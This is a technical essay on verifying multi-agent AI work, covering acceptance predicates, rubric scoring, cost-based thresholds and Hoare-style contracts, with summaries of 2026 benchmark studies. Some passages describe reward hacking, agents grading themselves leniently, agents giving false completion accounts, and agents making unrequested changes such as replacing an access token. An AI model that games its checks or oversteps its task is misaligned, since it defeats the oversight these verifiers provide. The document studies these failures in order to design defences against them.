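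An orchestrator that keeps rejecting an executor's work can use this distinction. Telling agent A that "row 57 has 12,500.00 but the scan has 1,250.00" will help it much more than a bare FAIL. But if A lacks the password for some of the scans, neither feedback nor more attempts will help until someone provides it.

### Goals, claims and rewards

*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines success as Goal ∧ Accept, because an environment can accept an executor's actions even when they don't complete what the user asked for. In the invoice job, the accounting software might accept A's table because every column has the right format, even though several amounts are wrong. It might also reject a correct table because the columns are in an unexpected order.

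In *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, a separate checker starts when the agent says it has finished. The checker gets only the original instruction and access to the machine. It never sees the agent's messages, plan or reasons, so a convincing but false account cannot influence it. It must find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. After a rejection, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix the problem.

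A reward is a number that training uses to make some behaviour more likely. Developers can turn a predicate into a reward by scoring 1 for PASS and 0 for FAIL, but this makes flaws in the predicate more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues examined an official check for a data-processing task that compared five totals but did not test which customer each transaction belonged to, so a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" received full marks. An honest executor is unlikely to produce that result by accident, so the flaw might do little harm when the check is used only to accept or reject work. But an executor in training could learn to take this shortcut, because it earns the same reward as doing the work.

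### A gate with eleven conditions

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a system that builds the separation between claim and acceptance into its software. A worker can propose that a task is complete, but only a verifier can admit the proposal, and the verifier has no power to alter the work. It accepts a claim only if all of these conditions hold:

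1. The claim fits the current objective and success criteria.
2. The worker has filed a claim that the task is done, not partly done.
3. Verification ran in the required mode.
4. The evidence reaches the required minimum.
5. It is clear who owns the task and who is accountable for it.
6. Nobody is relying on out-of-date shared information.
7. No blocking problem remains.
8. Any required escalation went to a diagnostic reviewer first.
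9. Someone has dealt with serious warnings or dismissed them under the rules.
10. No recovery is still under way.
11. Nobody has an active veto.

The outcome is "success" if all eleven hold. Otherwise it is "blocked" if the work is recoverable, and "failed" if it cannot safely continue within the present scope. It is "skipped" if verification has ended without accepting the claim but the system has not yet decided whether to recover or stop. A plain FAIL would hide these differences, which determine what the orchestrator should do next. Blocked work, for example, needs someone responsible for recovering it. The system also reports a simpler status, which is "accepted" for success and "withheld" for the other three outcomes.

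Most of the eleven conditions concern the process rather than the result. A table with a wrong amount could satisfy all of them if the evidence seemed complete, so this predicate needs a check of the table itself to support condition 4.

Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome ended in success. They stress that this is not the rate of correctly completed tasks. About 98% of the records came from a single reporting cluster, only 17 events came from production use, and the study did not compare the system with one that lacked the gate. The case study shows that a system can leave an auditable record of why it accepted each claim, but it provides no evidence that the gate improves the results.

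### What a good predicate requires

A predicate should reject the result of doing nothing. If ∅ is an empty trajectory, this condition is

V(T, E₀, ∅, E₀) ≠ PASS

Benchmarks have broken this rule on a large scale. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and 6% on its retail tasks. A later audit, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), found that an empty run still satisfied 5 of the 115 retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer asks for a refund on a flight that may be non-refundable. If the flight is non-refundable, a good agent looks up the ticket and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged, as an idle agent would. Comparing E₀ with E_f cannot distinguish the two agents, so the predicate has to check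 τ for the lookup or the refusal.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* adds a stricter requirement, that the check must also fail on the state a reference solution leaves when its key step is removed. The key step is the one where the usual method goes wrong in this particular environment. For agent A, it might be reading the German amount "1.250,00" as 1,250 rather than 1.25. A check that passes the table either way does not test the hardest part of the job.

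A predicate should also accept every correct result, however the executor reached it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, compares the final database with an expected one, so an agent can still pass if it works in a different order or recovers from a failed step. However, the check accepts only one final database, which is too strict when a task has several right answers.

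*MAC-Bench* (2026) tests its own grader for this problem. For each task, it creates six results whose correct verdicts are known in advance. Some make a different but permissible choice, such as giving a tenant another flat and changing the handover record to match, and the grader should pass them. Others leave the records inconsistent, for instance by keeping the old flat in the handover, and the grader should fail them. *ComponentBench* (2026) similarly lists near misses for each task, so that choosing the right setting without pressing "Save" does not count where the task requires saving.

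Zhang and colleagues suggest using the weakest comparison that still separates right results from wrong ones. In one task they describe, the verifier's writer could not see the single correct answer. Two of the AI systems writing verifiers guessed the answer and required an exact match, so their verifiers rejected the correct solution. The opposite error is to test something the executor could not have known. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* therefore requires the instruction to state every path, port and account name that a check uses, without revealing how to solve the task.

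When the state and the executor's account disagree, a verifier should go by the state. One verifier in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to establish whether a bank's agent had verified a customer's identity. It accepted a conversation in which the agent asked for a date of birth and the customer gave one, so it passed a run in which the agent had this conversation but never logged the verification. A second verifier required the database record and correctly failed the run.

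Finally, a predicate should specify what must not change, because a check for the requested change covers the fields named in the task, while accidental damage can occur anywhere. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models damaged records in 20 runs of one task. In 18 of those runs, they left the status field alone and altered something else, such as a description or the closing notes. The benchmark's check tested the status field and passed all 18.

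It is unclear how common such damage is in ordinary use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models and found unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal, but the benchmark deliberately included situations that invite such mistakes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) audited runs on more ordinary tasks and found that unrequested changes were rare. But when asked only to read an access token, three of four models tried to replace it.

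One remedy is to compare the whole of E₀ with E_f and allow only the changes on a list. *OSGuard* (2026) adds such checks to an existing benchmark, including file hashes, which are short codes that change if a file's contents do. A run succeeds only if it completes the task and passes these checks. The list must also allow for changes that happen anyway while an agent runs, such as growing logs and other people's work, or the comparison would reject good runs.

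### Conditions that hold throughout

Comparing the starting state E₀ with the final state E_f misses a harmful change that someone reverses before the run ends. If agent A makes the invoice folder public for ten minutes to use an online text reader and then closes it again, E₀ and E_f look the same. To catch this, the predicate also needs a condition that must hold at every moment of the run.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, write both kinds of condition for a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent must arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. It may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7. Let x be the current records, and let each booking (h, n, m) give a hotel, a night and an amount. The condition that must always hold is

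B(x) ⟺ spent ≤ 2000 ∧ disclosed ⊆ {consulate} ∧ rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booking (h, n, m)

and the goal is

Goal(x) ⟺ every night n in {1, 2, 3} has a booking (h, n, m) ∧ visa = granted

The full predicate requires B to hold at every moment and Goal to hold at the end. Both are needed because an agent that does nothing satisfies B, since it spends, discloses and books nothing, and an agent that spends €5,000 on the trip can satisfy Goal.

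Checking B only at the end would reveal that the passport had gone to a stranger, but too late to get it back. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require the agent to prove formally, before each tool call, that B will hold in every state the call could produce. A small program checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof is wrong. To collect its €300 fee, the agent must prove Goal, and the program rejects a payment request while the visa is pending. No formula can supply the hotel ratings, so both parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt, and the rating these produce counts as the truth.

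Ciliberto and colleagues prove that B holds throughout, whatever the agent tries. The proof assumes, among other things, that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do. It is also no use if the formulas don't express what the family wanted.

### A predicate for agent A

Let S be the set of 200 scans in E₀ and W the table that agent A leaves in E_f. Each row w names its scan, w.scan, and has five fields: supplier, invoice number, date, amount and currency. A first version of the predicate, P(E₀, E_f), is true when all of these hold:

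1. For every scan s in S, exactly one row has w.scan = s, and W has no other rows.
2. For every row w and every field f, w.f = printed(w.scan, f), where printed(s, f) is the value of f that appears on scan s.
3. E_f differs from E₀ only in containing W.

If A does nothing, condition 1 fails because there is no table. The predicate does not restrict how A reads the scans or what A says about its work. Condition 3 protects the scans. A script can test conditions 1 and 3 exactly, but condition 2 needs a person or a model to read the scans, and they should give no verdict if a scan is too blurred to read.

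Even so, P accepts some wrong tables. Suppose one scan is a credit note for a €1,250 refund from a supplier. The printed amount is 1,250.00, so a table that copies it satisfies P. Agent C will then add €1,250 to the quarter's spending instead of subtracting it, an error of €2,500.

P also rejects some correct tables. If one invoice runs over two pages and each page is scanned separately, a correct table has one row for both pages and 199 rows in total, so it fails condition 1, which requires 200.

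To repair the predicate, let each row list all its scans, and replace the first two conditions:

1. Every scan in S appears in exactly one row, every row lists at least one scan from S, and two scans share a row exactly when they show pages or copies of the same document.
2. Every field equals the value on that document, except that the amount on a credit note is negative.

| What the folder contains | What A returns | Correct? | First version | Repaired version |
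|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 one-page invoices | No table | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 200 one-page invoices | Correct rows in a different order | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| A credit note for €1,250 | An amount of +1,250 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| An invoice on two scans | One row for both pages | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| One invoice scanned twice | Two rows | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The orchestrator must also change A's instruction to ask for the list of scans and the minus sign, or the predicate will test for requirements A could not have known about. Any script that still expects 200 rows must be removed.

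The repair makes verification harder. Under the first version, a clerk could check each row against one scan. Now someone must also decide which scans show the same invoice, and 200 scans make 19,900 possible pairs. A script can narrow these down by looking for rows with the same supplier and invoice number, but it will miss a duplicate if A misread the number on one of the copies.

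## Graded acceptance with scores, rubrics and thresholds

A script can settle whether agent C's total equals the sum of B's euro column, but whether C's summary describes the largest expenses fairly is a matter of degree. A graded acceptance predicate allows for this by giving each result a number. Formally, it is a function from the evidence to the numbers between 0 and 1:

G(T, E₀, τ, E_f) ∈ [0, 1]

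A binary predicate is the special case in which G is always 0 or 1.

The orchestrator must still accept or reject C's page at the handoff, and a score of 0.8 does not determine which. It also needs a threshold t, so that it accepts the page when G ≥ t. The score and threshold together form a binary predicate again, with false accepts and false rejects. Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

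### What the number means

If a verifier gives an agent's summary a score of 0.8, that might mean the summary meets four of five criteria, that it is good but not excellent, or that it has an 80% chance of being correct. A threshold that suits one of these meanings can be wrong for another.

*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 web-application jobs, scores most tasks by the share of criteria met. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long command-line jobs, sometimes scores how close a result is to the target instead. For example, an agent that has to reproduce a published figure gets full marks within a set tolerance and fewer as its error grows. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) has a model read a trajectory and answer whether it succeeded, and the score is the probability the model gives to the word "True".

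An agent can score close to full marks on a task without completing it. *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows, each requiring a set of files, figures and reports. On the six electrochemistry tasks, average scores reached 94.9 out of 100, but no system fully completed any of them.

### Rules for combining criteria

Most graded scores come from a rubric, a list of criteria that usually have weights. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench divides each task into K subtasks, gives subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight wₖ, and computes

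R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

A task counts as solved if R is at least 0.95.

JoyFrontBench adds mandatory criteria to a threshold. Let A be the share of a task's criteria that the application meets, and let M be the mandatory ones, such as saved changes surviving a reload. A core task passes under this rule:

pass ⟺ A ≥ 0.8 and every criterion in M holds

The benchmark accepts an application only if it runs and all its core tasks pass in the same version.

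Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, keep the weighted sum but add two kinds of override. A failed gate, such as tampering with the project's own tests, reduces the score to zero. A failed blocker, which is an essential property of the change, caps the score at a value κ below 1, for example 0.6. With criterion scores cᵢ and weights wᵢ that sum to 1, the score is

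- 0, if any gate fails;
- min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κ), if all gates pass but a blocker fails;
- Σ wᵢcᵢ, otherwise.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LABFACTORY*, have an agent build software for a scientific task and do not average at all. Each subtest j has its own measure vⱼ and its own bar bⱼ, and the software must clear every bar:

accept ⟺ vⱼ > bⱼ for every j

Requiring each subtest score vⱼ to clear its own threshold bⱼ suits subtests whose measures have no common scale. The subtest with the smallest margin, vⱼ − bⱼ, is the closest to failing. Wu and colleagues report only software that cleared all its thresholds, so their results cannot show how often the rule rejects useful software.

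### Agent C's summary

Suppose the rubric for C's summary has five criteria, each weighted 0.2. The total must equal the sum of B's euro column, and the page must name the five largest suppliers, state the period, explain how B converted the currencies and fit on one sheet. C copies the total wrongly but meets the other four criteria. The summary scores 0.8 and passes a threshold of 0.8, even though it gives the finance director a wrong answer to the main question.

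Making the total mandatory prevents this. The table applies each rule to three versions of the summary, with a threshold of 0.8 for rules that produce a score.

| Rule | Wrong total, all else right | Right total, one other criterion missed | Right total, two others missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.8, accept | 0.8, accept | 0.6, reject |
| Threshold, with the total mandatory | Reject | Accept | Reject |
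| Total as a blocker, capped at 0.6 | 0.6, reject | 0.8, accept | 0.6, reject |
| Total as a gate | 0, reject | 0.8, accept | 0.6, reject |
| Every criterion must pass | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A blocker leads to rejection only if its cap is below the threshold. With a cap of 0.9, the summary with the wrong total would keep its score of 0.8 and pass.

Giving the total a larger weight would also work, but only a few criteria can be weighted this heavily at once. A result that fails one criterion of weight w and meets all the others scores 1 − w, so a threshold t rejects it only if w is greater than 1 − t. At a threshold of 0.8, each essential criterion needs a weight above 0.2, so there can be at most four of them. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a measure of this weakness called "failure score retention". It is the largest share of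 the score that a result can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. If the total is C's only core criterion, that share is 0.8.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that, for any choice of positive weights, a weighted average can rank a system that fails a critical criterion above one that does better on it. If one system scores 0 on a critical criterion of weight w and 1 on everything else, it averages 1 − w. It therefore ranks above a system that scores b on every criterion whenever 0 < b < 1 − w, even though it is worse on the critical one. Lonkar concludes that an average can be used to rank systems that have already met the critical requirements, but should not be used to decide whether they meet them.

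### Strict conjunction or partial credit

Requiring every criterion to hold is called strict conjunction. The main argument for it is that the next agent, or the client, may depend on the part that is wrong. In JoyFrontBench's main test, five coding models had an average task score of 87.69%, but only 51.52% of their applications met the acceptance rule. One personal-finance dashboard scored 90.48%, but when the judge entered a transfer of −5, it dropped the minus sign and asked for confirmation of a $5 payment. It also failed to update the budget view after a valid transfer.

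Even a high threshold can let incomplete work through. Across the 17 models on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the average pass rate was 6.4% with a threshold of 0.95 and 3.2% with a threshold of 1. About half the runs that passed at 0.95 therefore scored below 1.

Averaged scores do more damage when a model trains on them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small language model trained on medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as its reward. Its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to earn points by giving easy advice. Asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

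Shortening the answers by 42% did not change the physicians' score, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered a third of the loss. This is good evidence that the aggregation rule caused part of the loss, although a language model, not a physician, applied the physicians' criteria. The full method, which also voids a group if the answer makes a specified serious mistake, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model.

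*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that, with the criteria and the verdicts on them fixed, neither changing the weighting scheme nor adding a hierarchy consistently improved evaluation. This suggests that an orchestrator should put more effort into writing good criteria than into adjusting their weights. But the experiment compared ways of averaging, which all let a strong result on one criterion make up for a weak result on another, so it doesn't show whether rules that prevent this would help.

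Partial credit preserves information that a bare FAIL discards. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, ten of the 17 models completed no task perfectly, so a rule requiring every check to pass would rank them equal. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earned full marks in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

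An orchestrator can use the same information to decide what to do with a failed subtask. Li and colleagues found 14 runs in which an agent scored at least 0.75 but stopped on its own, with time left, before reaching the passing mark. A list of the failed checks might be enough to finish such a job. Runs that timed out averaged between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, and probably needed a new plan or a different executor. Fine grades also help an orchestrator choose among several attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that when a model judge gave coarse scores on Terminal-Bench, 27% of comparisons ended in a tie.

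Strict conjunction also produces more false rejects as the list of criteria grows. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each of ten criteria, it will reject a correct result about 18% of the time. *FrontierChallenge* averages three passes by a model judge and sets its bar at 99.9 instead of 100, so that small variations between passes do not fail a complete job. Conjunction is even harsher when some criteria are matters of taste, on which competent evaluators disagree.

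When a task has few criteria, a threshold can amount to requiring all of them to pass. Missing one of four criteria, for example, leaves a score of 75%, below JoyFrontBench's threshold of 80%. On the benchmark's public problems, 86.6% of core tasks had so few criteria that all of them had to pass. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on the threshold, averaging 58.22% on those problems at a threshold of 0.75, 50.89% at 0.80 and 44.89% at 0.90.

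Accepting a result is separate from describing it, so an orchestrator can require the result to meet every criterion that the next agent depends on and still keep the full list of scores for retries.

Vrdoljak and colleagues found that failed blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of runs and failed gates zeroed another 2.3%. Removing both rules would have raised the best model's score by 3.7 points and left the ranking unchanged. A buyer comparing models could therefore almost ignore these overrides, but they matter to a maintainer deciding whether to merge a change they affect.

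### Setting the threshold from costs

When the score is a probability, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Let p be the probability that a result is correct, Cₐ the cost of a false accept and Cᵣ the cost of a false reject, and suppose correct verdicts cost nothing. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)Cₐ, because the result is wrong with probability 1 − p. Rejecting has an expected cost of pCᵣ. Accepting is at least as good when

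(1 − p)Cₐ ≤ pCᵣ

Adding pCₐ to both sides gives Cₐ ≤ p(Cₐ + Cᵣ), so the orchestrator should accept when

p ≥ Cₐ / (Cₐ + Cᵣ)

If sending the finance director a wrong summary is nine times as bad as making C redo a correct one, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5.

The formula changes if the alternative to accepting is a human review, because the reviewer's time costs the same whether or not the work was correct. Let c be the cost of a review, L the loss from an undetected error and r the probability that an error remains after the review. Lonkar shows that a review is worthwhile when

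p < 1 − r − c/L

With c = 1, L = 9 and a perfect reviewer, the orchestrator should ask for a review whenever p is below about 0.89. If an error remains after 5% of reviews, the threshold falls to about 0.84 because a review is less useful.

Both rules need calibrated scores. A score is calibrated if, among all results that score p, a fraction p are correct. The share of criteria met is generally not calibrated. C's summary with the wrong total meets 80% of its criteria, but its probability of being correct is zero. An orchestrator can test calibration by carefully checking past results that scored about 0.9 and counting how many were correct.

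Calibration alone does not make a score useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a verifier can be perfectly calibrated by always giving the average success rate. If 70% of C's summaries are correct, a verifier that gives every summary 0.7 is calibrated, but a threshold of 0.9 would reject them all.

The score must also be calibrated for what the orchestrator is accepting. Suppose each of the 200 rows in agent A's table has a 99.9% chance of being correct, and errors are independent. The whole table then has only about an 82% chance of being correct, so it falls below a threshold of 0.9 even though every row is far above it.

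Language models sometimes change their probability estimates when told how bad each kind of error would be. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers how likely program changes were to fail their tests, using one passing and one failing change for each of 360 software issues. In matched requests, they told the reviewers either that a false accept and a false reject were equally bad or that a false accept was ten times as bad. This information has no bearing on whether a change works, yet the stated probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the movement was clearly larger than that.

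Under the tenfold penalty, the reviewers' decisions were worse than rejecting every change. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities from the requests with equal penalties and applied the threshold for the tenfold penalty in code. This reduced the losses for all four reviewers, but none did better than rejecting everything. An orchestrator should therefore ask for the probability without mentioning the penalties and apply the threshold itself. If hardly anything then passes, the verifier is too weak for work in which a false accept is so harmful.

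Choosing a threshold from a small sample is also risky. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied yes-or-no decisions such as whether to block an unsafe input. Simple methods of choosing a threshold exceeded the intended risk in about half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for a method that accounts for the limited sample size.

A sample with no errors can also give false confidence. By Lonkar's formula, if n independent checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 200 checks, the bound is about 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 2,995 error-free checks, and more if many invoices come from the same supplier and are likely to share a mistake.

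### Rubrics written before the work starts

An orchestrator that writes its rubric after seeing the result may choose criteria that the result happens to meet. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the rubric written and frozen before the work begins. In its system, SERA, an agent (the parent) can delegate a subtask to a copy of itself (the child), which can delegate further.

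For each subtask, the parent writes criteria in ordinary language and gives them weights wⱼ that sum to 1. After the child finishes, another copy of the model reads the child's trajectory and the final state. It decides whether the child completed the subtask at all, which sets a gate g to 1 or 0, and gives each criterion a score cⱼ between 0 and 1. The child's score is

s = g · Σ wⱼcⱼ

An attempt that runs out of steps scores zero, however many criteria it seems to meet. For attempts that pass this gate, strong results on some criteria can still make up for weak results on others.

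Lyu and colleagues train a single model to do three jobs, and each training update rewards only one of them:

- To train it to solve subtasks, they reward each child with its rubric score s and the top-level agent with the real outcome of the whole task.
- To train it to divide tasks, they reward each delegation by the share of the lowest-level subtasks it covers, provided the whole task succeeds.
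- To train it to write rubrics, they run eight attempts at the same subtask from the same starting point and get a verdict on each from outside the model.

The rubric-writing reward depends on whether the rubric ranks the successful attempts above the failed ones. For each pair in which attempt i succeeded and attempt j failed, the penalty is

max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ)

where δ is a fixed positive margin. There is no penalty if the success scores at least δ more than the failure. A rubric that gives both the same score, perhaps because its criteria are too easy, receives a penalty of δ.

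Lyu and colleagues tested SERA with a four-billion-parameter model on two text-based games. In TextCraft-Synth, agents craft items from recipes, and a program can check every subtask. In TextWorld-Sync, several agents cook in a shared kitchen, and a language model provides the outside verdicts on subtasks. The comparison system, RAO, trains the same kind of recursive agent but rewards each subtask based on an outside checker's pass or fail verdict.

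| Training method | TextCraft-Synth, tasks solved | TextWorld-Sync, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| RAO, with pass-or-fail rewards | 68.93% | 51.93% |
| Rubric rewards, without training in rubric writing | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| Rubric rewards, with training in rubric writing | 74.84% | 60.26% |
| Full SERA, which also trains task division | 74.31% | 65.07% |

A graded reward alone helped in one game but not the other. Training the model to write better rubrics helped in both games, and helped most where subtasks were hard to check. In TextWorld-Sync, the full system needed about 36,000 outside verdicts, compared with 148,000 for RAO.

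When one model writes the rubric, does the work and grades it, the same gap in its knowledge can affect all three steps. If the model does not know that a credit note reduces spending, the parent will leave that rule out of the rubric, the child will add the amount, and the grader will miss the error. Freezing the rubric does not help, because the rule was missing from the start. Training can make this worse, since a model rewarded according to its own grades could learn to write lenient rubrics and grade generously.

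Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could game its own grades, and they rely mainly on outside verdicts to prevent this. They do not train rubric writing on the outcome of the whole task, because the rubrics and the work could then change together in ways that raise the scores without improving anything. An experiment on TextCraft-Synth supports their caution about the choice of reward. Success fell from 74.84% to 65.77% when they also rewarded rubrics for spreading scores widely, which requires no outside verdict. Inflated grades cannot raise the reported success rates, because the games' own programs decide whether each whole task is complete. But the evidence covers one small model in two artificial games, and both games supplied outside verdicts on subtasks, which an orchestrator in ordinary work may not have.

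SERA's scores also can't yet be used to decide whether to accept a result at a handoff. The training rewards a rubric for scoring good attempts above bad ones on the same subtask, so scores of 0.4 and 0.2 can earn the same reward as 0.9 and 0.7. Lyu and colleagues use the scores after training to choose between two attempts, which requires only a correct ranking. Before applying a cost-based threshold of 0.9, an orchestrator would have to find out how often results with that score are correct.

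## When accepted parts add up to a finished task

An orchestrator can accept every part of a job and still get the wrong result. Whether the whole job is acceptable depends on how the parts' acceptance predicates combine. To separate this question from verifier errors, we assume for now that every verifier applies its own predicate correctly.

### Hoare's rule of composition

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for what a program achieves. In its modern form, {P} A {Q} means that if P is true before program A starts, and A finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Programs that run one after the other obey this rule:

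from {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, infer {P} A; B {R}

For agents, Q is the acceptance predicate at the handoff. If A turns any situation that meets P into one that meets Q, and B turns any situation that meets Q into one that meets R, then A followed by B leads from P to R, and nobody has to study the two together to establish this. The orchestrator can also replace A with another executor that guarantees the same Q, without rechecking B.

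What A guarantees and what B assumes are rarely identical. Hoare's rules of consequence allow for this, as long as A's guarantee Q implies B's assumption Q′. Suppose agent A in the invoice job guarantees a three-letter currency code in every row. If agent B assumes only that the currency field isn't empty, the handoff is safe. The handoff wouldn't be safe if A guaranteed only a non-empty field and B assumed a three-letter code.

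For the whole chain from A to B to C, with Pre for what an agent assumes and Post for what it guarantees, four implications must hold:

- starting state ⟹ Pre(A)
- Post(A) ⟹ Pre(B)
- Post(B) ⟹ Pre(C)
- Post(C) ⟹ the orchestrator's goal

The last three concern only the predicates, so the orchestrator can test them before any agent starts work.

The rule doesn't guarantee that programs finish, and a program that runs forever satisfies {P} A {Q} for any Q. The rule also doesn't cover programs that run at the same time. If a clerk edits A's table while B is converting it, Q may stop being true after the handoff. Susan Owicki and David Gries later extended Hoare's method to such programs by also requiring a proof that no program's steps can invalidate another's proof. An orchestrator can often avoid the problem by giving B a frozen copy of the table.

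### Contracts

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, treats the precondition and postcondition as a contract between a client, which asks for a subtask, and a supplier, which does it. In his example, the client of a Paris courier must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes nothing.

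A contract also determines who is at fault. In Meyer's scheme, a broken precondition is the client's bug and a broken postcondition is the supplier's. An orchestrator can use this to decide which agent has to redo its work. If B's conversion fails because a row has no currency, the orchestrator should send the table back to A, because asking B to try again would be pointless.

Meyer argues against having both sides check the same condition, because redundant checks add complexity and new places for bugs. A gate at the handoff follows this advice by testing A's table once, so that B can rely on it. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a client that meets the listed conditions is entitled to the listed result. Orchestrators often break this rule by accident, because they know what the job is for but the executor sees only its instruction.

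Meyer argues in *Design by Contract*, an interview with Venners, that good components are not enough in a large system. Each interaction between two components also needs an explicit list of their obligations to each other. Engineers call the corresponding proof method assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part's guarantee holds only while its assumption holds, so someone must show that the other parts and the environment keep that assumption true.

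### Two correct parts and a wrong total

Suppose A returns a correct record for every invoice. The acceptance predicate for B requires each euro amount to equal the original amount converted at a published exchange rate, to the nearest cent. B uses today's rates and makes no arithmetic errors. Both results pass, and C adds the column correctly.

The finance director wanted each invoice converted at the rate for its own date. If a dollar was worth €0.92 on the date of a $10,000 invoice and is worth €0.86 today, the report shows €8,600 for that invoice instead of €9,200. For each row w of the table:

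- B guarantees w.euro = w.amount × rate(w.currency, today)
- C must assume w.euro = w.amount × rate(w.currency, w.date)

C can guarantee the right total only under this assumption. B's guarantee would have to imply it, but does so only for invoices in euros or in a currency whose rate hasn't changed. Both results met their predicates, so neither verdict was a false accept, and more accurate verifiers would not have helped. Comparing the predicates would have revealed the gap before B converted anything.

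The obvious fix is to make B guarantee the rate for the invoice date, which means B now depends on a field it did not use before. A can satisfy its own predicate by copying "07/08/2026" as printed, but B cannot tell whether that means 7 August or 8 July. So A must now guarantee an unambiguous date. Strengthening one agent's guarantee can require stronger assumptions about its input, which earlier agents must then guarantee.

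### Completion graphs

The exchange-rate failure is one of several ways correct pieces can leave a job incomplete. *INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies these failures to generate practice tasks for training agents. It describes each task with a "typed completion graph", which has nodes for evidence, decisions and required effects (such as an updated record) and three types of connection. The examples below come from language models' attempts at the generated tasks.

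| Connection | What it links | What the agent got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A decision to the evidence and rules that govern it | It found a $35 payroll refund and a genuine approval | The approval was for a correction of working time, not for the refund |
| Coupling | Several decisions or effects to a condition they must meet together | It calculated that an electrical panel had 53 kW to spare | It assigned 88.5 kW to that panel by counting another panel's spare capacity too |
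| Realization | A decision to every record that must reflect it | It held back a net payment of $1,296.80 | It left out the $1,760 gross cost, which the accounts still had to show |

The exchange-rate error is a failure of grounding, because B chose the rate without using the rule about invoice dates. If B fixes its table but C's summary keeps the old total, that is a failure of realization.

Outputs can agree with one another and still be incomplete. In a task about staff training, the schedule matched the published list, but both omitted two of the six employees who were due for training. Hao and colleagues therefore use the source files to record the set of objects that each required effect might apply to. In the invoice job, this would mean counting the invoices in the folder of scans, because a check that starts from A's table cannot detect an invoice that A left out.

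Three agents turn the graph into a folder of files, a request and a private rubric. A model then attempts the task, and a model judge inspects the resulting files and can run its own scripts on them. It accepts an attempt only if every mandatory criterion passes. Hao and colleagues trained two Qwen models this way, each on 8,957 of its own accepted attempts. They tested them on AutomationBench (business workflows), JobBench (professional tasks) and Harvey LAB (legal work). The larger gains on JobBench came from Qwen3.6-27B, whose scores out of 100 were:

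| Training | AutomationBench | JobBench Main | JobBench Easy | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.33 | 14.11 | 54.46 | 73.96 |
| Attempts accepted by a judge that only read text | 13.17 | 15.14 | 56.53 | 75.28 |
| Attempts accepted by a judge that could inspect files and run scripts | 18.33 | 18.46 | 61.10 | 77.85 |

The other model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gained 3.20 to 4.50 points with the second judge. The training clearly helped on tasks that other people had written.

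These results do not show that the graph was responsible, because Hao and colleagues never trained a model on tasks generated the same way but without the graph. The models might have improved because they practised on long, varied jobs and learned only from their successes. Variety did matter, since scores rose when the same number of attempts covered more professional fields. Training on an existing dataset, ClawGym, lowered three of the four scores for both models, but ClawGym's attempts were also much shorter and did not come from the models being trained.

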